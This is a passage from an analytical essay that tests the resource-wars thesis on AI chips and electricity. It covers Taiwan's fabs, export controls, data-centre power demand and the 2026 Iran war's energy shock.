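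The 2022 argument relied partly on China's weakness, which has since lessened. At the time SMIC, the largest Chinese chipmaker, was about four years behind the leaders and could make its best chip only slowly, on older machines. Epoch AI found that by 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, partly because official Nvidia sales had paused. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet made a working chip. The gap is still wide. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

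This progress weakens the hollow-prize argument less than one might expect. Engineers tune a fab's process to particular machines, so China could not simply replace broken ASML machines with its own. The skills that would help China run a captured fab would also help it build its own, which would reduce its need to capture one. Conquest would be most tempting if China could keep Taiwan's fabs running but could not yet build equally good ones. China does not seem to have reached that point, although a Chinese EUV machine that worked at scale would bring it much closer.

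The embargo is less certain to hold. In *Silicon Hegemon*, Collins and Erickson (2023) describe a 2027 scenario in which China takes over TSMC without invading Taiwan. Chinese exercises around the island frighten off shippers and insurers, TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, and a Chinese state-backed group offers to buy 51 per cent of the company in return for safe passage. The fabs stay intact. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States would then have to choose between servicing them and losing most of their own advanced chips. Collins and Erickson think it very plausible that they would agree to service the fabs, and point to Western reluctance to cut off Russian oil after the invasion of Ukraine.

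They consider the scenario unlikely, and accept that unwilling engineers could ruin production just by taking less care. But captured chip factories would remain of little value only as long as other governments were willing to bear heavy losses to keep them that way.

### Captured chips lose their value

Seized AI chips would lose their advantage faster than seized oil, which burns just as well after ten years, because newer and more numerous chips keep adding to the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a state seized 10 per cent of it and could add nothing afterwards, its share at that rate would fall to 3.8 per cent after one year and 1.5 per cent after two. If the world total tripled every year, the share after two years would be 1.1 per cent. For the capacity to run AI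 agents, which also depends on memory and on links between chips, Epoch AI estimates 4.6-fold growth in a year. At that rate, the seized tenth would shrink to less than half of one per cent after two years.

This arithmetic works well for a raid on another country's data centres but badly for an invasion of Taiwan, because growth in the world's stock of chips comes largely from Taiwanese fabs. If those fabs stopped, the stock would grow far more slowly until other countries replaced them, and the chips already in use would hold their value for perhaps three years or more. The ageing argument also assumes that a government cares about its position several years from now, which it might not if it thought a brief lead in AI would be decisive.

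A state can also use compute without owning chips, which has no real equivalent in oil. OpenAI relies on rented capacity, in 2026 mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A company in Shanghai can use a data centre in another country by moving only data. In its work on chip smuggling, Epoch AI noted that American rules generally allowed such rentals, with restrictions on the customer and the purpose of the computing. Washington could forbid them, though, so renting helps a state that is short of chips but gives it little protection from weaponised interdependence.

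Better algorithms let a country do more with the chips it already has. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched an OpenAI model and was far more efficient. But a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that DeepSeek had evaded the export controls by buying Nvidia chips through Singapore, so R1 does not clearly show that algorithms can replace hardware. The country with the most chips can use the better algorithms too. And despite the gains in efficiency, the amount of compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

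### Keeping chips from a rival

Much of the contest over AI chips is about denying them to a rival. The United States imposed export controls in October 2022 to slow China down, not to get more chips for itself. Washington has since wavered. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts how the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and then allowed them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials took offence and told companies not to buy the H20, and the internet regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. This would be odd behaviour for a country desperate for chips, and Beijing was apparently more concerned about depending on American technology than about a shortage.

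Proposals to destroy Taiwan's fabs also aim at denial. "Broken Nest", a 2021 article by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, suggested that the United States and Taiwan should try to deter a Chinese invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants. The threat would deter only a government that wanted the plants. Kumar compares such plans to the British attack on the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir in July 1940, which kept the ships out of German hands.

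Cutting off a state's supply of a resource can lead to war even where conquest would bring little benefit. Oil is a precedent. In the summer of 1941 the United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, cut it off to curb Japanese expansion in Asia. Japan's leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering. The Stimson Center warned in 2022 that Xi Jinping and other Chinese policymakers saw the denial of chips as an attempt to block their country's rise, and considered this the most serious future challenge to peace in the region. Still, China is in a much less desperate position than Japan was, since it makes chips of its own. It also has no equivalent of the Dutch oilfields to capture.

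A government that fears falling behind could also attack to stop its rival from pulling ahead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any state that bids for dominance in AI should expect others to sabotage it, by cyberattack or, if that failed, by striking its data centres. The difficulty of running a captured fab would not deter such an attack, because the attacker doesn't need working chips afterwards. The main restraints are fear of retaliation by a nuclear power and doubt about whether the rival's lead is decisive. Both seem strong at present, but the doubt would weaken if leaders came to believe that AI was about to settle the balance of power.

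A blockade of Taiwan is probably the most practical way for China to deny chips to the United States. Chinese forces have already rehearsed one. When Templeman and Mastro wrote, Taiwan required a reserve of only eight days' supply of natural gas, so a blockade might cut power to the chip factories even without an attack on them.

But China would suffer as well. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States. American export controls, however, reduce what China stands to lose. The fewer advanced chips China can get from TSMC, the less it gives up by stopping everyone else from getting them.

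### Does the silicon shield protect Taiwan?

Many Taiwanese hope that chips make war less likely. According to this "silicon shield" theory, China would not dare to destroy its own supply of chips, and the United States would have to defend its access to them. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, has called the industry a "holy mountain range" that protects the country. Strategic Analysis' *What a Taiwan war would mean* cites a February 2026 estimate by Bloomberg Economics that a war would cost $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 per cent of world output. Taiwan's economy would shrink by 40 per cent, China's by 11 per cent and America's by 6.6 per cent.

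Defense Priorities gives a good reason to doubt that the chips add much to this deterrent. China can wait until it makes enough of its own if it fears losing them, and if it is willing to risk war with the United States, it has already accepted much larger losses. A 2016 RAND study estimated that a year of severe war would cost China 25 to 35 per cent of its output.

China's aims in Taiwan also predate the island's chip industry. Beijing has claimed the island since 1949, and shelled outlying islands held by Taiwan's government in 1954 and 1958. An American firm opened the first semiconductor plant in Taiwan in 1966, and TSMC was founded in 1987. Chinese leaders describe unification as a "historical mission". A Chinese economist said in 2022 that the country must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, but one economist's remark is weak evidence of government policy.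 Beijing is also spending heavily to make its own chips, which suggests that it is not counting on capturing Taiwan's industry.

Klare's reasoning may fit the American side better. Templeman and Mastro report that many people expect the United States to use force to protect its access to Taiwan's chips, as it has done for oil. That would extend the Carter Doctrine to chip factories. Officials already talk about Taiwan in such terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese military action would set off an "economic apocalypse", according to the news site Semafor.

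Yet a war with China would harm the United States far more than losing the chips would, as Defense Priorities argues, and an American military build-up might convince Beijing that it had to act soon or never. The United States is also trying to depend less on Taiwan's chips. On 4 December 2026 Trump left for Phoenix to attend the groundbreaking for the fifth phase of TSMC's complex there. Each new fab in Arizona reduces the damage a blockade of Taiwan would do, but also slightly weakens the American reason to break it.

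Taiwan's chips meet three of the four conditions for a resource war. Demand exceeds supply, at least until companies build more fabs. The main source is an island that a nuclear power claims, and both Washington and Beijing treat chips as vital. The fourth condition fails because an army that seized the fabs probably could not keep them running. That is a good reason to doubt that China would invade Taiwan for its chips, but a much weaker reason to doubt a blockade or a preventive strike, since a government can deprive its rival of chips without securing the supply for itself. It would still need to believe that its rival would lose more than it would. The estimates above suggest that China would lose more than the United States, but they measure economic output, and a government afraid of losing a race in AI might care more about who ends up ahead in AI.

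## Do states fight over the electricity that AI needs?

Klare noticed how much electricity computing needs long before AI made it a political issue. In his 2001 *Foreign Affairs* article, he argued that new technology would relieve some shortages but bring problems of its own, such as Silicon Valley's soaring demand for power. He was writing during California's electricity crisis. Federal investigators later found that poor market design and manipulation by traders such as Enron had made a real shortage much worse.

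Klare returned to the subject in October 2025. In *Trump’s AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment* (Klare, 2025), he describes planned data centres the size of small cities and warns that power and water may limit them. Five that OpenAI plans to build would together need as much electricity as 3 million households. He expects AI companies to compete with American states and municipalities for this power, and bills to rise as a result, but he does not suggest that countries will fight over it.

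Klare compares AI with the atomic bomb rather than with oil. Robert Oppenheimer and other leaders of the Manhattan Project kept building the bomb in 1945 after their original reason, the fear of a German bomb, had disappeared. Klare thinks Trump made a similar choice by removing restraints on AI without knowing what would follow. In this comparison, the danger comes from what the technology can do and from rivals who soon catch up. Klare returned to AI in The Nation in March 2026 with *AI Goes to War*, about automated targeting, autonomous weapons and nuclear decisions.

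Most attempts to apply the resource wars thesis to AI have come from writers other than Klare. In *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, published by the International Monetary Fund, Van de Graaf (2025) argues that energy, chips and minerals will determine which countries and companies dominate AI. Klare has not rejected this reading, and he dislikes official talk of an existential struggle for AI dominance, which resembles his old worry about securitisation. But he has not predicted wars over AI's electricity.

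### How much electricity do data centres use?

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Consumption by data centres that specialise in AI grew by 50 per cent. The agency expects the total for all data centres to reach about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3 per cent of world electricity demand.

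The United States and China account for most of the growth in data centres' electricity use. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) put data centres' worldwide consumption at 415 TWh in 2024, with about 45 per cent in the United States and 25 per cent in China. The agency expected annual use to rise by about 240 TWh in the United States and 175 TWh in China by 2030, to roughly 425 and 280 TWh.

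Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, forecast in 2024 that American data centres would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, up from 176 TWh in 2023. Their share of the country's electricity would rise from 4.4 per cent to between 6.7 and 12 per cent. Klare quotes only the top of this range and applies it to AI data centres, although the laboratory counted all data centres.

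The range is wide because efficiency and use are both changing fast. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But people are giving AI harder work, and generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

The world's electricity supply is growing by more than data centre demand, though that demand is large for a single industry. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that solar output alone will rise by about 600 TWh in 2026, more than the increase the agency expects in data centre demand between 2025 and 2030. China uses roughly 10,000 TWh a year, and the IEA expects that to grow by 5.5 per cent in 2026. At that pace, it takes China about four months to add the extra electricity its data centres will need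 by 2030.

### Why electricity is a poor prize

Tankers can carry oil from almost any producer to almost any port, but electricity has to travel through power lines. Without batteries, customers have to use it almost as soon as it is generated. Only a few per cent of the world's electricity crosses a border. An invader seeking another country's electricity would need its power stations, their fuel and a working grid, and would then have to build data centres there or run cables home.

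Russia's capture of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022 shows how hard it is to take electricity by force. The plant, Europe's largest, produced about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity before the war. It stopped supplying the grid that September and was still shut down more than three years later.

Countries also have many ways to make electricity. American technology companies have signed contracts for nuclear power, including from a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Atmos' *AI's Energy Reckoning Has Arrived* describes companies building their own gas turbines and states such as Georgia keeping old coal plants open. The IEA thinks that between 15 and 27 gigawatts of gas generators at data centres could be running by 2030, mostly in the United States. These generators let companies avoid waiting for the grid, but they are expensive because a reliable supply requires 30 to 70 per cent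 more generating capacity than the data centre needs. Turbines are also scarce after orders jumped by 70 per cent in 2025, and, as with chips, the shortage is largely due to limited factory capacity.

Developers can build data centres where power is available. Lipstein and Kneese (2026), in *US Critical Mineral Aggression Abroad Connected to Data Center Fights at Home*, see American pressure on Venezuela and Greenland and the disputes over data centres as one struggle, but they concede that a developer who meets protests can move to the next town, while a mine has to stay with its ore. Their argument works better for the minerals in batteries and power equipment than for electricity itself. Moving a data centre costs far less than a war, although the new site still needs a grid connection and Washington restricts which countries can import the best chips.

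### Prices, connections and sites

The contest that Klare foresaw in 2025 has begun. AI companies can outbid most other users because electricity is a small part of their costs. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $40 billion to build and equip and lasts five years, which works out at $8 billion a year. Running it constantly on power at $80 a megawatt-hour would add about $700 million a year. A 30 per cent rise in the price of power would then increase the total annual cost by only about 2.4 per cent. The same rise would be much harder on a household with a tight budget.

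Yet data centres do not always raise other people's bills. A hypothetical grid that delivers 10 TWh a year and has annual fixed costs of $1 billion would have to charge $100 per megawatt-hour to cover them. If data centres buy another 2 TWh and the grid has room for them, the charge falls to about $83. If they require new lines and power stations costing $400 million a year, it rises to about $117, unless regulators make the data centres pay the difference. The IEA likewise says that new demand can lower prices where there is spare capacity and raise them where supply is tight.

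Supply is tight in PJM, the grid that serves northern Virginia's huge cluster of data centres and all or part of a dozen other states. The price that PJM pays power stations to be available rose about ninefold in its July 2024 auction. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the resulting cost to data centres, including ones not yet built.

Local opposition has also grown. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* urges communities to restrict or ban data centres and states to adopt moratoriums, arguing that the promised economic benefits do not appear. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B, a news site, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

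These votes have not stopped construction. Industrial Info Resources, a market research firm, was tracking $160 billion of American data-centre projects due to start in the last quarter of the year. Developers can still look for more welcoming counties, though they will find fewer if votes keep going this way. Trump has tried to override local resistance and, Klare reports, has threatened to punish states that limit AI. This is securitisation of a sort, but the two sides are contesting the issue in elections, courts and regulators' hearings.

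### The war on Iran

The best counter-example is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by obstructing traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. About a fifth of the world's oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas (LNG) normally pass through the strait.

Oil passed $100 a barrel in the second week of March, according to Democracy Now!'s *Fossil Fuels as Weapons of War* (2026). The price dropped in June when American and Iranian officials agreed to end hostilities and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, according to Swagath's *Brent crude falls after US and Iran agree on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). In July it fell to $71.09, its lowest since before the war, according to Al-Monitor's *Oil prices ease as OPEC+ increases production, Hormuz traffic rebounds* (2026).

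The peace did not last, and by mid-September only four vessels a day were using the strait, as Stephen reported in *Oil crisis deepens*. Shipping had largely recovered by 2 December, but oil was at $96.30 after five tankers struck mines in two days, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026). Analysts at the bank ING still expected a surplus in 2027.

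For electricity, the loss of gas mattered more. In many markets, the most expensive power station needed to meet demand sets every station's price, and in Japan and much of Europe that station often burns gas. The IEA found that wholesale electricity in Japan and the European Union cost over 30 per cent more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. American prices barely changed, because the country produces its own gas and can export only as much as its terminals can handle. China gets only about 3 per cent of its electricity from gas. The United States and China, which have the most data centres, were therefore well protected from the largest energy shock on record.

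### Power and helium for Asia's chipmakers

Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea were more exposed. Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in 2025 and makes nearly half of its electricity from imported gas. It had been buying about a third of that gas from Qatar, whose tankers have to pass through Hormuz. But the IEA reports that major economies adapted to the loss and still met rising demand for power. New export plants, mainly in North America, supplied more gas, and several Asian countries burned more coal. In November, TSMC's problem was still that customers wanted more chips than it could make.

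The severe shortages were in poorer countries. Bangladesh and Pakistan had to conserve fuel and cut electricity use. The Philippines declared an energy emergency and put government agencies on a four-day week, as Klare (2026) notes in *Trump Risks a Greater Catastrophe in the Iran Conflict*. This fits Klare's 2001 warning about countries too poor to buy the alternatives, but none of the three went to war for fuel.

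When Qatar's LNG plants stopped, they also stopped producing helium, a less obvious weak point for chipmakers. Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers and flush out equipment, and for some of these jobs they have no good substitute. Qatar's natural gas contains only a trace of helium, but LNG plants concentrate it as a by-product because it remains a gas at the temperature that liquefies natural gas. Qatar had produced about a third of the world's helium this way, and South Korea had bought nearly two-thirds of its helium from Qatar.

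Iranian strikes also damaged the plants. Klare reports that they knocked out two production lines at Ras Laffan, Qatar's main LNG site, which had cost $26 billion to build. State-owned QatarEnergy estimated in March that the damage would reduce its helium exports by 14 per cent even after shipping resumed. Helium, like gallium, is a by-product, so a high price does little to increase production. Chipmakers can recycle some helium, however, and because it is a tiny part of a chip's cost, they can outbid most other buyers when it is scarce.

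### Attacks on data centres

The war damaged data centres directly. Amazon said that drones hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates at the beginning of March, and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. In April the IEA noted that data centres had become targets in conflict zones. Iran had no prospect of using the computers itself, so the attacks are consistent with an aim of denying them to a rival, as a strike on a rival's chip factories would be.

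The evidence that the war delayed the Gulf's large AI projects is thinner. The best-known project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened it in April. That month the IEA thought that the crisis could affect where companies build data centres, but that its broader consequences were still unknown. Cheap energy drew these projects to the Gulf, and if investors now leave, they will do so because the region is dangerous. Companies would then be moving away from contested energy, whereas under Klare's thesis states would fight for it.

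### Was it a war for energy?

Klare thinks oil was a large part of the reason for the war. In *It's Always the Oil*, written during Trump's first term, he argued that oil was at the root of the crisis with Iran, even if officials never used the word. In a 2026 interview, Curwood's *How Oil Fuels Conflict and War*, he says he thinks Washington wanted to control the flow of oil, and through it the world economy, rather than seize oil for its own use.

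Klare's own account of the war with Iran in *The Nation* makes this hard to accept as the main motive. He writes that the United States aimed to topple Iran's clerical government and destroy its nuclear facilities and military power. Oil was also flowing through the Strait of Hormuz until the attack. Phenomenal World (2026) notes that five of the seven countries in which Trump had intervened were rich in oil, but doubts that the interventions were oil wars, because American companies were reluctant to drill more when oil was already plentiful.

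Energy was much more clearly Iran's weapon. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s Iran conflict* describes the closure as a bet that economic pain would make Washington stop the war. *The Iran War and the Weaponisation of the Global Energy System*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, explains that this suited Iran because its conventional forces were much weaker and geography was its strongest advantage. Iran used its control of a chokepoint to coerce others, much as China does with its refineries, but Iran enforced the closure with mines and missiles.

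A war can become partly about energy after it starts. Once Iran had closed the strait, reopening it became a reason for the United States to keep fighting, and Klare discussed naval escorts and even a landing on the Iranian shore as possible next steps. The Carter Doctrine also helps explain why American forces were in the Gulf. This gives some support to Klare's claim that governments use force to keep oil moving, but very little to the idea that they fight to get electricity for AI.

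Many governments responded to the shock by trying to reduce their need for imported fuel. Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026) reports that, by the IEA's count, 25 countries had announced new electrification policies since February. Fatih Birol, the agency's head, told Evans (2026), in *IEA*, that the crisis was "turbocharging" the change. Solar power creates a new dependence on China, which makes most of the panels. But if that supply stopped, a country could keep using the panels it has for decades, whereas it would soon run out of gas if it lost its gas supplier.

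Governments treat electricity for AI as a vital interest, but that is the only one of the four conditions for a resource war that it clearly meets. Demand exceeds supply around some American data centres, but not worldwide. Most of the power comes from inside the country that uses it, so the condition about disputed places applies mainly to fuel importers such as Taiwan. An invader could rarely secure the supply by seizing it, because it would have to keep a hostile country's grid running. As with chips, cutting off a rival's supply is much easier than taking it.
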